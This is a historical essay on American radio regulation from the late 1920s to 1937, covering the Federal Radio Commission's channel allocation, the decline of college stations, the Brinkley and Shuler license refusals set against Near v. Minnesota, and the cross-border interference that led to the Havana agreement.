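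A clear channel prevented the whistle by keeping a second carrier off the frequency. The station could then serve listeners as far away as its power allowed, including farmers who had no station nearby. The commission expected clear-channel stations to use at least 5,000 watts. It also allowed 50,000 watts as an experiment, although its chairman, Ira Robinson, wanted a limit of 10,000.

General Order 40 divided forty clear channels equally among five zones, giving each zone eight regardless of its size. The Northeast had one clear channel for about every 16,000 square miles, while the West, including Alaska, had one for every 222,000. Relative to population, the West had the most, with one for every 1.4 million people, compared with one for every 3.5 million in the zone from Pennsylvania to Michigan. An engineer trying to reach the most listeners probably would not have divided the channels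 equally.

The commission estimated that the plan had room for 315 full-time stations, of which 40 would be clear-channel, 125 regional and 150 local. There were still about 600 stations. Clear channels took up 44 percent of the American channels but provided only 13 percent of the full-time places. There was good reason for this, since even a hundred local stations could not have served a distant farm. But it meant the commission had to decide which stations, about half the country's total, would share their hours or close at sunset.

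### Daytime hours

A "daytime" station could operate only when it would not cause a whistle on its channel. It generally had to close at the month's average sunset time. A "limited-time" station could also use evening hours that the main station on the channel was not using, such as the late evening in the West after an eastern station had signed off. The main station could take those hours back on reasonable notice.

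These rules followed from the way signals travel after dark, and they applied to commercial stations too, but they were particularly hard on colleges. Most of the adults a college hoped to teach by radio worked during the day, and the academic year ran through the winter, when daytime stations had to close earliest. The commission gave almost all the educational stations part-time assignments, most of them limited to daytime hours.

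A college station with only a few hours was also more vulnerable to commercial stations on the same channel, which could apply for some of its time by arguing that they would use it better. The commission then notified the college and held a hearing, normally in Washington. The first licenses under the new plan lasted less than three months, so a college that successfully defended its hours could soon face another application.

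The procedure was demanding even for a station that had done nothing wrong. If the commission was not satisfied that a renewal would serve the public, it mailed the station notice of a hearing at least 20 days away. The station had to reply at least ten days before the hearing and estimate how long its case would take. The commission did not accept unsworn letters and resolutions as evidence, so a college could not rely on letters of support from farmers.

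The Federal Radio Commission mailed hearing notices to 1,744 applicants in all radio services in the year to June 1929 but held only 229 hearings, according to its *Third Annual Report* (1929). It denied most applicants who did not ask for a hearing or failed to appear. Radio Doings' *Radio Commission Faces Heavy Schedule* (1930) reported that the commission planned to hold five hearings a day that autumn and that about 400 station owners were dissatisfied, about half of them broadcasters.

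### The University of Arkansas station

The University of Arkansas obtained a broadcasting license in December 1923 and used the call letters KUOA from February 1926. After the reallocation, KUOA shared time on 1,390 kHz, a regional channel, with KLRA, a commercial station in Little Rock. KUOA's director complained that the commission had taken every hour worth having. He said it cut off a station's limbs and left it to die, and so could boast that it had never closed an educational station.

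In 1931 the university's trustees leased KUOA to outside operators to save money during the Depression. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *KUOA Radio Station* quotes Robert Leflar, who wrote the university's centennial history, as calling the lease one of the university's "serious errors of foresight". Leflar blamed the university, while the director blamed the commission. Both could be right, because the trustees might have kept paying for KUOA if it had still been able to broadcast in the evening, when people were free to listen.

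### The Great Lakes decision

The commission explained its preference among stations most fully in 1929, in a dispute over 870 kHz, a clear channel in Chicago. Before the reallocation, WLS, which Sears, Roebuck had founded for farmers, had five-sevenths of the time on the channel. WCBD, which belonged to the leader of a religious community in Zion, Illinois, had the rest. The commission moved WCBD to another frequency, where it could operate only by day and had to share those hours equally with another station. It gave WCBD's old time to WENR, owned by a group of utility companies. WENR then asked for half the time on the channel, WLS asked for all of it, and WCBD asked to come back.

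The commission's statement said that between two stations with otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better right, unless the other's service was substantially better. The commission therefore had to explain what good service was, and its explanation depended on whom a station serves. A telephone company serves the people who send messages, so it must carry everyone's calls on equal terms. The commission thought a broadcaster was more like an electric company, which owes its customers good light but need not buy coal from everyone who offers it. On this view, a station owed its listeners good programs but did not have to give airtime to everyone who wanted it.

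The commission also held that a station must not discriminate among its listeners. Each station should offer every substantial group in its area something in a "well-rounded program" of music, religion, education, news, market reports and public discussion. In the commission's view, a station that broadcast for only one group wasted the channel for everyone else.

The commission then turned to stations that existed to spread a particular doctrine, which it called "propaganda stations", though it said it did not mean the term as an insult. It argued that the band had no room for every religious, political and economic school to have its own station, and that licensing a few would give them an unfair advantage over the others. It wanted their ideas to reach the public through stations offering a "general public service". The commission said it would not have given a propaganda station sole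 use of a clear channel if it had been starting afresh. Because the law before 1927 had let such stations start, the commission would not close them all, but it would generally give them the less desirable frequencies and hours.

Advertising was an obvious difficulty for this argument, because a store that owns a station also has a private purpose. The commission replied that the exception was "only apparent", because advertising paid for the programs and there would be no broadcasting without it. A company buying goodwill needed a large audience, so it had a reason to pay for programs that many people would enjoy. Advertisements were also easier for listeners to recognize than propaganda. The commission therefore counted an advertising-funded station as a general public service, as long as it kept its advertising within limits.

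This argument about incentives was reasonable, but it proved less than the commission wanted. Advertisers need large audiences of likely customers, and serving those audiences doesn't reliably meet the needs of small or poor groups. The commission also assumed that commercial stations would give time to any important doctrine. It promised to consider complaints if they did not, but a group refused time would have had to wait until the station's license came up for renewal for its complaint to have much effect.

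The distinction was also hard to apply. WENR's owners had a large private interest in public opinion about utilities, and WLS had been founded by a company that sold goods to farmers by mail, yet the commission treated both as general service stations. The statement also did not class colleges as propagandists. A college station that broadcast concerts, lectures and crop prices might have met the test of a well-rounded program better than many commercial stations. Colleges were more vulnerable to the commission's other requirements, which included modern equipment and continuous service on a regular schedule during the hours when people usually listened. A daytime station could hardly meet the schedule requirement.

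Public ownership did not help stations. When New York City defended its station, WNYC, the commission said that a city had to meet the same test as a private company, although participants in Hoover's first conference had wanted public institutions to have priority over private owners.

Only four commissioners took part in the Great Lakes case. They unanimously refused WLS's request for the whole channel but split two to two on the requests from WENR and WCBD, so all three applications failed. The stations appealed to the D.C. court, which could still rewrite the commission's decisions then. The court gave WENR half the channel's time and WCBD none (*Great Lakes Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, Martin, 1930).

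The opinion does not mention propaganda stations. Martin found that WCBD offered a "comparatively limited public service", although he called its programs popular with many people of other faiths. He credited WENR with good programs, a 50,000-watt transmitter and financially sound owners. The station had cost more than $450,000, and its owners were spending more than $300,000 a year on it. He thought two-sevenths of the time was too little to run such a station economically. By that reasoning, a station could get more hours by spending more, which few colleges or churches could afford to do.

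The commission treated organized labor in much the same way. The Chicago Federation of Labor's station, WCFL, had been licensed in 1926 to use 610 kHz. After the reallocation, it applied for a better assignment, and the commission refused. The commission reasoned that if labor could have a channel, so could the Masons, the Odd Fellows, the Methodists and the Baptists, and there were not enough channels for them all. It held that stations should serve the general public and not "group or class interest".

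The D.C. court upheld the refusal in 1930, saying that "meritorious stations" should not lose privileges they had prepared for at great cost. NAB Reports later printed the passage in an item about Westinghouse's station KYW. The court's principle protected the commercial stations whose time WCFL wanted, but it had not protected WCFL from losing 610 kHz.

### The number of stations lost

The fullest count of educational stations is in Frost's *Education's Own Stations* (1937), a history of the broadcast licenses issued to educational institutions. Frost counted 202 licenses between 1921 and 1936. By the start of 1937, 164 had lapsed or passed to other owners, and 38 remained. Frost worked for the National Advisory Council on Radio in Education, which favored cooperation with commercial stations over separate channels for colleges.

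Frost's total includes many stations that closed before the commission existed. In *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), the historian Robert McChesney counts 95 college and university stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many in 1930. Few colleges obtained new licenses after 1927, so if the two counts are roughly comparable, about 100 of Frost's 164 losses came before the FRC's first meeting. Running a station was evidently difficult for a college even when licenses were available on request.

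The later decline was still much steeper than that of broadcasting as a whole. There were 696 stations of all kinds in June 1928, and the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1933) gives 599 for June 1933, a fall of 14 percent in five years. The number of college stations fell by more than half in three years. Station counts understate the change, because a college station with six daytime hours a week counts the same as a network station that broadcasts all evening. McChesney estimates that by 1934 nonprofit stations provided only about 2 percent of broadcasting time.

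The networks grew quickly over the same period. By McChesney's figures, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), including their affiliates, accounted for about 30 percent of stations in 1931, or nearly 70 percent when stations are weighted by power and hours. The weighted share is a better guide to what listeners could hear, though it may exaggerate the networks' control, since most affiliates had independent owners and also broadcast their own programs. By another count, 21 of 24 clear-channel stations went to network affiliates. That count evidently omits some of the 40 clear channels, perhaps those that two stations shared by splitting the hours.

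The commission did try to limit network programs. General Order 43, printed in Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928), would have barred clear-channel stations within 300 miles of one another from carrying the same program for more than an hour each evening. It exempted stations on the same frequency and programs of extraordinary national interest. The rule had a sound purpose, because a clear channel did little for listeners if it duplicated a program they could already hear. After what it called a "storm of protest" from listeners, the commission postponed the order five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it took effect.

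### McChesney and his critics

McChesney argues that the commission imposed a commercial system on American radio with little public debate. He says that in the early 1920s hundreds of nonprofit groups ran stations, and most businesses with stations used them to publicize a newspaper or a department store. As late as 1927, the newspaper publishers' association thought direct advertising by radio was almost impossible. Bunk's *Before Net Neutrality, There Was Radio Regulation* summarizes McChesney's argument that the commission then drew up its plan after private meetings with network executives and engineers. A year later, the commission described nonprofit stations as propaganda.

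The commission's reports support part of this. It held a hearing on the new allocation in April 1928, largely at the request of the broadcasters', dealers' and manufacturers' associations. The hearing and the engineers' conference before it were on the record, but most of the people the commission heard represented the industry. Congress had given the commission a public-interest test and a regional quota, but had never voted on whether advertisers should pay for most of the country's broadcasting.

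Other historians doubt the outcome was so one-sided. Michael Socolow, on a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026), called the system's development "a little bit more contentious" than usual accounts suggest. Allison Perlman, on the same panel, was closer to McChesney. She said the commission saw labor, educational and immigrant stations as serving narrow audiences, and so gave the more valuable frequencies to commercial broadcasters.

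Lack of money is the best alternative explanation for the losses. Many colleges had started stations as engineering projects and did not budget for programs or new transmitters. The early losses Frost recorded and the lease of KUOA both fit this account. Commercial stations, by contrast, earned more as their audiences grew. A commission report to the Senate, printed in Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1932), put the industry's gross receipts for 1931 at more than $77 million from 607 stations, an average of about $128,000 each. Technical rules added to the colleges' costs, especially when regulators cut the permitted frequency error from 500 cycles to 50. Those rules were necessary, but a commission that wanted to keep college stations could have given them more time to comply.

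Many listeners also preferred the entertainment on commercial stations, and the protest against General Order 43 suggests that they valued network programs. Their opinion of college stations is harder to judge, because they could seldom hear one in the evening. A college station with poor hours attracted few listeners, which then became a reason to give the station's hours to someone else.

Educators complained of a "continual encroachment" by commercial stations in *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), which appeared in Education by Radio, the bulletin of a committee that wanted channels reserved for education. The bulletin also accused commercial broadcasters of saying in public that educators had failed at radio, then asking the commission for more time and power on the ground that much of their own programming was educational.

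McChesney's account of how the commission made its decision is better supported than his account of what the decision caused. Perhaps half the station losses came before the commission acted, and the Depression would have closed more stations under any plan. But the allocation took away the evening hours that might have made a station worth funding. The contention that Socolow describes did occur, mostly after the assignments of November 1928, when any change would have meant taking time from stations already using it.

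### The Wagner-Hatfield amendment

Reformers had their best chance in 1934, when Congress was replacing the Radio Act. Father John Harney led the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order whose New York station, WLWL, had been reduced to about fifteen hours of airtime a week. He proposed reserving a quarter of all broadcasting facilities for nonprofit groups. Senators Robert Wagner, a New York Democrat, and Henry Hatfield, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the proposal as an amendment to the communications bill.

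The amendment, printed in NAB Reports (1934), would have required the new commission to reserve a quarter of broadcasting facilities for "educational, religious, agricultural, labor, cooperative, and similar non-profit-making associations". These facilities had to be as desirable as those of commercial stations, so the commission could not have met the requirement with daytime hours and 100-watt stations. A quarter of the clear channels, for example, would have been ten. The nonprofit groups had about 2 percent of the air time, so a quarter would have been roughly a twelvefold increase. The amendment would also have canceled every existing broadcasting license within 90 days so that the commission could redistribute them.

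The plan addressed funding by requiring that nonprofit stations get enough facilities to operate "on a self-sustaining basis". In practice, this would have let them sell advertising. Senator Dill, who was managing the bill, used the provision against the reformers. Many of them had attacked commercial radio for its advertising, and he could now say that they wanted to sell it themselves. The provision was sensible, since stations with good frequencies but no income would have ended up like KUOA, but it made the proposed stations harder to distinguish from the ones they would replace.

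A quota would also have left the commission to choose among churches, unions and colleges, the problem it had raised in the WCFL case, and the amendment gave no rule for choosing. But a quota would have stopped a college from losing its place simply because a commercial station could afford better programs.

The broadcasters lobbied hard against the amendment, and on May 15, 1934 the Senate rejected it 42 to 23. The Communications Act instead required the new FCC to study whether Congress should reserve a fixed percentage of facilities for nonprofit programs. After hearings that autumn, the FCC advised against it in January 1935 and said that educators should cooperate with existing stations. Nonprofit groups had more success in the new FM band, which commercial stations had not yet filled. In 1945 the FCC reserved 20 of the band's 100 channels for noncommercial educational stations.

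## Licenses refused for what was broadcast: Brinkley and Shuler, 1930 to 1932

In the disputes over WENR and WCFL, the FRC judged stations' programs to decide who should have a frequency. In 1930 and 1931 it went further and refused to renew two stations' licenses, mainly because of what their owners said on the air. Section 29 of the Radio Act denied the commission any "power of censorship", so the D.C. court had to explain why the refusals were not censorship.

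### The medical question box

John R. Brinkley, a physician and surgeon, ran a hospital and a 5,000-watt radio station, KFKB, in Milford, Kansas. In November 1929 he transferred the station to a corporation in which he held only three of the thousand shares, but his wife held 381 and he still controlled it.

Brinkley broadcast what he called the "medical question box" for half an hour three times a day. Listeners sent him their symptoms in letters signed with a code name. He diagnosed each one on the air and usually recommended his own medicines, which the public knew only by number. The druggists who sold them belonged to an association he had formed, and they paid a fee on each sale of certain preparations. According to Justice Robb (1931) in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission*, Brinkley prescribed for 44 patients in the broadcast of April 1, 1930, and recommended his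 own preparations to 34 of them. In one typical answer, he said that a listener in Dresden, Kansas, probably had gallstones, corrected this to kidney stones, and prescribed Nos. 80, 50 and 64 with plenty of water.

KFKB took in $37,901 from February to April 1930. Druggists' fees provided $27,856 of this and the hospital paid $6,500 for advertising, so about 91 percent came from Brinkley's own businesses. The station earned more when he prescribed more to people he had never examined.

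The American Medical Association and other medical societies brought charges against KFKB. The commission notified the station of a hearing on May 5, 1930. The letter mentioned reports that the station had strayed from its frequency and broadcast indecent language and false statements, and added that the commission might rely on other grounds.

KFKB's objections to the hearing appear in the printed record of its appeal to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930). The station complained that it had about two weeks' notice instead of the usual 20 days, and that the commission refused to make the charges more specific. The commission's lawyer dropped the frequency charge only after KFKB put an engineer on the stand to answer it. KFKB also claimed that the hearing had become a fishing expedition for the medical associations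 and the *Kansas City Star*, which were fighting Brinkley in other proceedings. This is KFKB's account, but the commission's own letter supports the complaint that the charges were vague.

On June 13 the commission voted three to two against renewal. Ira Robinson, who had presided at the hearing, and Eugene Sykes wanted to give KFKB a probationary license on condition that Brinkley stop prescribing over the air. Robinson did not object to the station promoting the hospital and compared this to electrical companies promoting their business on their own stations. According to KFKB, one of the three commissioners in the majority heard none of the testimony and the other two heard little of it.

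The commission filed its written reasons on July 2, after KFKB had appealed. It held that a doctor who prescribed for patients he had never seen, relying only on their letters, endangered public health. It also found that Brinkley ran the station only in his personal interest. Finally, it argued that answering individual letters was "point-to-point communication", like sending telegrams, which an international convention did not allow on a broadcasting license. That was strained, since anyone could listen to the answers, and KFKB said it had tripled the program's time because of public demand. The D.C. court did not rely on this argument.

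### How the court defined censorship

The D.C. court let KFKB stay on the air during its appeal but upheld the commission's decision in 1931. Brinkley's lawyer had argued that the refusal was indirect censorship, based on no more than a fifth of the station's programs. Robb answered that the commission had not tried to examine any broadcast "prior to its release". It had only taken note of the station's past conduct, "which is not censorship".

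Robb reasoned that the shortage of frequencies forced the commission to consider the quality of each station's service. He considered a station's record good evidence of its future service, and he found nothing in this record to suggest that Brinkley would change. He added that Congress had not meant broadcasting to be "a mere adjunct of a particular business". Like the commission in the Great Lakes case, he said the band did not have room for every business or school of thought.

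The court also accepted the commission's findings of fact unless they were clearly against the evidence, so Robb did not ask whether the probationary license would have been enough.

The proposed probationary license would have taken an hour and a half of Brinkley's programming off the air each day and left listeners the music, lectures and livestock prices that nobody had complained about. But it would also have barred him in advance from broadcasting certain material, which was closer to Robb's definition of censorship than closing the whole station. The condition would probably have survived a challenge, since it concerned medical treatment and the sale of drugs. If the same reasoning were applied to political talk, though, the harsher penalty of closing a station would be easier to defend than restricting what it broadcast.

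Section 29 also forbade the commission to impose any regulation or condition that would interfere with free speech by radio. A refusal to renew might interfere with speech even if no official read a script beforehand. Robb did not discuss the free-speech provision. The commission's refusal ended Brinkley's career in American broadcasting, though he soon reached American listeners from stations in Mexico.

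### Shuler's attacks on Los Angeles officials

Robert Shuler was the minister of Trinity Methodist Church, South, in Los Angeles. The church operated the radio station KGEF, which broadcast for 23¼ hours a week, but the commission found that Shuler was the station's real owner and dominated it.

When the church applied for renewal in September 1930, many city residents protested. An examiner heard ninety witnesses in January 1931 and recommended renewal, despite misgivings about some of the broadcasts. An objector challenged the recommendation, and in November the full commission refused the license. It said that Shuler had used the station to attack the Roman Catholic Church, that his broadcasts were "sensational rather than instructive", and that courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice through his radio talks. This time the D.C. court refused to keep the station on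 the air during the appeal.

The church's lawyer was Louis Caldwell, who as the commission's first general counsel had issued its 1928 statement on the public interest. Broadcasting's *Counsel Asks Writ Of Supreme Court In Shuler Appeal* reported that he petitioned the Supreme Court in December, before the lower court had ruled, on the issues of free speech, censorship and property. The Supreme Court's *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), an entry dated January 18, records that petition. It evidently failed, because the D.C. court decided the case that November.

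Justice Groner (1932), in *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission*, listed at length what Shuler had broadcast. Shuler had attacked judges over cases they were still hearing and accused some of them of immoral acts. He had charged the bar association with sinister motives in recommending judges, defamed the board of health, and called the city's labor temple a bootlegging and gambling joint. When asked to justify these statements, he could say only that they expressed his own sentiments. He had also disparaged Jews and often attacked Catholicism. He once announced that he would reveal damaging information about a prominent man, whom he did not name, unless he received a contribution of a hundred dollars, and several people paid.

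The church argued that the refusal violated the First Amendment. Groner agreed that a citizen has the right to speak first and answer for any abuse afterwards. But he held that the government could refuse to renew the license of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter". Shuler could still criticize officials and religions as freely as before, but he had no right to do so on a radio frequency, which Congress controlled. Otherwise, Groner warned, broadcasters could "inspire political distrust and civic discord" and face only slander suits.

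The church also claimed that the government had taken its property without compensation. Groner compared the license to permission to build in navigable water. In an earlier case, a lumber company had built a wharf in Norfolk harbor with Virginia's consent. The federal government later moved the navigation line, leaving 200 feet of the wharf beyond it, and could require the company to remove that part without compensation. Groner reasoned that a broadcaster likewise accepts a license knowing that Congress can withdraw it in the public interest.

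### The protection of an abusive newspaper

On June 1, 1931, between the two radio rulings, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar case about a newspaper, *Near v. Minnesota*, by five votes to four. The *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis had published nine issues in the fall of 1927. They accused the police chief of taking part in graft and claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging. Much of the writing was crudely antisemitic.

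A Minnesota law let a judge shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance unless the publisher proved that his charges were true and that he had published them for good reasons. A judge used the law to close the *Saturday Press* and bar its owner, Near, from publishing any paper of that kind. Near faced up to a year in jail if he disobeyed.

The state argued, much as Robb had, that no official had read the paper before it came out and that the judge had acted on issues already in print. Justice Pierce Butler accepted this argument in his dissent. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, rejected it because the law's effect was to stop future issues on the basis of past ones. He reasoned that a publisher with a right to print one issue without restraint could print nine, because "he does not lose his right by exercising it". The officials whom Near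 had accused could still sue for libel.

Hughes also reasoned that if a state could make a publisher prove the truth of his charges to a judge, it could make him prove it to an administrative officer, and complete censorship would be only a step away. Shuler came close to having to prove his charges to administrative officers. He had to convince a commission that his station deserved to continue, and his failure to support his accusations counted heavily against him.

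| | KFKB | KGEF | *Saturday Press* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Prescribing for unseen patients | Unsupported accusations and religious attacks | Accusations of official corruption |
| Who closed it | Commission, 3–2 | Commission, against its examiner's advice | State judge |
| What the owner had to prove | That renewal would serve the public | That renewal would serve the public | Truth and good motives |
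| What the owner could still do | Speak and print elsewhere | Speak and print elsewhere | Publish a paper the court found acceptable |
| Result on appeal | Refusal upheld | Refusal upheld | Order struck down |

Groner cited the Near decision for the general rule against prior restraint, but he did not explain why Hughes's reasoning did not apply to KGEF. He wrote that the First Amendment restricted Congress's power over radio no more than the Fourteenth Amendment restricted the states' power to protect public welfare. This comparison hurts his argument, because Minnesota had used that same power against Near, and the Supreme Court had just held that the Fourteenth Amendment forbade that use of it.

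Even Butler's dissent gives Groner only limited support. Butler thought the traditional rule against prior restraint was aimed at licensing officials who could silence the press at will, and he defended the Minnesota law partly because it left the decision to a court. The radio commission was a licensing body, though it did not read scripts.

Near's newspaper did not prevent anyone else from publishing, but KGEF used hours on a frequency that another station might have wanted. A broadcaster could not have an unconditional right to a frequency when there were not enough for everyone who wanted one. The commission's refusal also left Shuler every other means of reaching the public, whereas Near risked jail if he started a similar paper.

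But the shortage of frequencies did not require the commission to judge whether a minister's charges against public officials were fair. Neither the KFKB opinion nor the KGEF opinion compared the station with a rival that would have used the frequency better, as the commission later did when it preferred the station in Gary to the two in Chicago. Review after the broadcast could also work much like advance restraint. KFKB's last regular license ran for three months, so an owner who wanted to keep the station had to consider how the commission might judge each program when the license came up for renewal.

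### What other law could have done

The case against Brinkley was stronger than the case against Shuler because it depended on a danger to patients. The commission had to decide only whether a doctor could safely prescribe from a letter, not whether Brinkley's opinions were acceptable. Medical witnesses could testify about that, and the station's accounts showed his financial motive. The finding that he ran KFKB in his personal interest was much weaker, because most commercial stations also served their owners' businesses.

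The Kansas medical board revoked Brinkley's license to practice medicine in September 1930, three months after the commission's vote. Patients could also sue him for malpractice, and he could face mail fraud charges over the pamphlets he mailed. Each remedy had gaps. Kansas had little control over treatment in other states, and a woman who took his tonic for three months might never learn whether it had harmed her. The losses were spread across many listeners, as with radio interference, so lawsuits were a poor substitute for stopping the broadcasts. A ban on prescribing by radio would have dealt with this danger without closing the station.

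Other laws could address Shuler's worst conduct more directly. Courts had already punished him for contempt. The people he accused could sue for defamation, and prosecutors could have investigated his demand for a hundred dollars as extortion. Section 29 also made indecent language on the air a crime. Shuler might have had no money to pay libel damages, a weakness in libel law that Butler had stressed in the Near case, but a trial would at least have tested whether a particular accusation was false.

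Stations could also be sued for what they broadcast. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1932), a trade newsletter, reported that Nebraska's Supreme Court had held a station liable for a political speaker's defamatory statements. Because the Radio Act forbade stations to censor candidates, a station could owe damages for statements it could not legally remove.

None of these laws was much use against Shuler's general attacks on Catholicism or his slights against Jews, because an insult to a whole religion rarely gives one person a legal claim. Licensing let the commission act against such speech, even though Shuler could lawfully have printed or preached it. The commission had a reasonable case for stopping Brinkley's prescriptions but a poor one for closing KGEF over religious and political attacks, even though some of Shuler's other conduct deserved punishment.

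### Other stations

The commission rarely refused a license outright over content. A newspaper headline after the KGEF ruling called Shuler the third crusader taken off the air. Three stations would be about half of one percent of the 607 operating in 1931. Refusals over content are hard to count exactly because the commission often considered programs together with equipment, finances and the needs of a region.

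The effect on other stations is much harder to judge, because a program that an owner quietly drops usually leaves no record. The commission could put pressure on a station without refusing its license. It had warned owners in its 1928 statement against using their time for private quarrels, and Robb quoted that warning when he upheld the decision against KFKB. The commission could also call a hearing on charges as broad as those in the KFKB letter. A hearing was expensive even for a station that won, so many owners would have found it cheaper to drop a troublesome speaker.

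This gave stations a clear reason for caution, but it does not show how many acted on it. The Nebraska ruling also gave them a reason to avoid abusive speakers, so even if such programs had measurably declined, the commission would not have been the only cause. Complaints about federal influence continued. Broadcasting (1939) printed a speaker's attack on a rule for international broadcasts. He asked who was to define culture and warned of the "stigma of governmental censorship". His objection is evidence of resentment, but it does not identify any program that a station had given up.

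## Frequency agreements between countries, 1927 to 1941

The FRC could refuse to renew John Brinkley's license in Kansas, but it could do nothing about the station he opened in Mexico in 1931. It had no control over other foreign transmitters either, and many of them reached American receivers by skywave after dark. The *North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement*, a 1937 treaty reproduced by World Radio History, includes tables of the distances needed to prevent interference. Two 50,000-watt stations on the same channel, with ordinary antennas, had to be 652 miles apart to protect each other's service by day and 3,660 miles apart at night, which is more than the width of the United States. The FRC could clear a channel of every other American station and still lose much of it to one station in a neighboring country. American stations had already caused Canada the same problem by occupying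 its channels after Hoover lost control of frequencies in 1926.

### The Washington conference

On October 4, 1927, less than seven months after the FRC first met, President Coolidge opened an international radio conference in Washington. Hoover presided and called it "the largest international conference of history". According to *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington* (1928), delegates of 78 governments signed a convention and general regulations on November 25, and 75 accepted supplementary regulations.

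The delegates divided the spectrum by use. Their table, printed in the ITU's *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1928), reserved 500 kHz for calls and distress signals from ships. It assigned 550 to 1,300 kHz to broadcasting, and 1,300 to 1,500 kHz to broadcasting and a single maritime frequency. Amateurs, aircraft, radio beacons and long-distance telegraph services had bands elsewhere. American broadcasters already used 550 to 1,500 kHz, so they had to change little. Stations broadcasting below 300 kHz, in Europe and elsewhere, were supposed to move into one of the approved bands within a year of the rules taking effect.

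The governments also agreed to phase out spark transmitters, the old telegraph sets that spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies. They banned new sets on land immediately, all sets on land from 1935, and all remaining sets except low-power ones from 1940.

A government could otherwise assign any frequency to any station "upon the sole condition that no interference with any service of another country results". When it chose a frequency for a new station, it had to avoid, as far as possible, interfering with international services whose frequencies other governments had already reported to a central bureau. This favored earlier users, much as Judge Wilson had favored WGN over its Chicago rival. The bureau registered frequencies but could not refuse them, so governments that disagreed had to negotiate. According to the ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Washington,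 1927)*, the conference also created a permanent technical committee, known by its French initials as the CCIR, to advise on radio engineering.

The regulations required every private transmitter to have a license from its own government. A country that preferred to leave interference to the courts would still have had to issue licenses, although it could have issued them to anyone who asked. Each government decided who got a license, how many stations to allow, and how much frequency error to permit. The table did not limit the power of medium-wave broadcasters. Most importantly for North America, it gave the same band to broadcasters everywhere without dividing the channels between neighboring countries.

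The next world conference, at Madrid in 1932, combined the telegraph and radio treaties in one International Telecommunication Convention. The conference did not divide the broadcasting channels either, but the convention let neighboring countries make regional arrangements. Some governments would not commit fully even to the worldwide table. A protocol printed by the ITU records that the Soviet Union reserved the right to use certain bands for services it specified, and that China made a reservation based on the Soviet one.

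### Brinkley's station in Mexico

North America had only an informal understanding from 1924, which divided its 96 channels between the United States and Canada. Taishoff (1932) pointed out in *Cuba Looms as New Menace to U. S. Radio*, an article in the trade magazine Broadcasting, that Mexico was not a party to it. Mexico could therefore license stations wherever it liked without breaking an agreement, and American investors were paying for about ten new stations of substantial power there, mostly near the border.

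Brinkley's station, XER, was the best known. The chamber of commerce in Del Rio, Texas, had suggested that he build across the Rio Grande at Villa Acuña, where officials offered ten acres, according to the Whitehead Museum's *Radio XER & XERA*. Accounts of the station's initial power range from 50,000 to 100,000 watts, but the trade press of the time reported 75,000. In one week of early 1932, XER received 27,717 pieces of mail, according to HistoricalMX's *I Heard it on the X*.

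XER broadcast on 735 kHz, halfway between CKAC in Montreal on 730 and WSB in Atlanta on 740. CKAC and WSB each used only 5,000 watts. Listeners to either station could hear a 5 kHz whistle, and XER's program overlapped half of that station's signal.

In October 1932, Mexico authorized XER to use 500,000 watts, ten times the power of the strongest ordinary American stations. The station could also alternate between 735 kHz and 655 kHz, the latter falling between the frequencies of WSM in Nashville and WEAF in New York. Broadcasting's *Brinkley's XER is Authorized To Use 500,000 Watts Power* reported that the station would be the most powerful in the world. Because signal strength at a given distance rises with the square root of the transmitter's power, the increase would have made XER's signal about 2.6 times as strong. Brinkley was then running for governor of Kansas and campaigning mostly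 over XER.

The National Association of Broadcasters protested to the State Department, but it had little legal basis for its complaint. Arthur Scharfeld, a lawyer for several of the threatened stations, told an American Bar Association committee that broadcasters were helpless without a treaty to protect them. He evidently thought the general duty agreed at Washington did little. The Federal Radio Commission could only send its information to the Secretary of State.

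### Mexico's reasons not to cooperate

Mexican officials tolerated men like Brinkley because the United States and Canada seemed to have taken all the long-range frequencies for themselves, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Border Radio*. *WCFL vs. Border Blaster XEAW* (2014), an article on a radio enthusiast's site, likewise concludes that a country without clear channels had little incentive to restrain the border stations. The lack of clear channels also affected stations that Mexicans ran for a Mexican audience. The ruling party's station in Mexico City, XEO, had permission to increase its power to 5,000 watts on 940 kHz, but stations in six mainland American cities and one in Honolulu already used that frequency.

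Mexico also had a financial reason. Taishoff reported an annual federal fee of one dollar per watt, plus payments for the concession. At that rate XER would have owed $75,000 a year at its original power and $500,000 at the new one. He reported that Brinkley was taking in $1,000 to $1,500 a day, or roughly $365,000 to $550,000 a year. The higher fee would have taken nearly all of that income or exceeded it, so Brinkley probably paid less than the standard rate or earned more than Taishoff thought. Even a much smaller payment would have mattered to a government short of money.

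Taishoff wrote that private groups had also used the threat of interference to demand money, telling certain American stations to pay substantial sums or have high-power Mexican stations built on their wavelengths.

American broadcasters offered Mexico little in return for its restraint. In a 1932 protest, they asked the State Department to preserve the status quo in Mexican frequencies, power and new construction until the governments could find a solution, which would have left Mexico with no clear channels in the meantime. The Mexican government could act against Brinkley when it chose to. It closed XER in 1934, according to SNAC's *Roth, Durell M*, an archival biography of a man connected with border radio, but Brinkley was back the following year.

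### The Havana agreement

Agreements between two neighbors could not solve the problem, because the interference covered the whole continent, as the Canadian Communications Foundation's *The Havana Treaty of 1937* explains. On December 13, 1937, delegates from Canada, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Mexico and the United States signed the North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement, usually called NARBA, in Havana. They extended the band to 1,600 kHz, which raised the number of channels from 96 to 106, and divided them much as the FRC had done in General Order 40:

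| Channels | Number | Main purpose | Station power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 59 | Wide areas, including distant farms | 10,000 or more for dominant stations; 250 to 50,000 for secondary ones |
| Regional | 41 | A city and the country around it | 500 to 5,000 |
| Local | 6 | A town and its suburbs | 100 to 250 |

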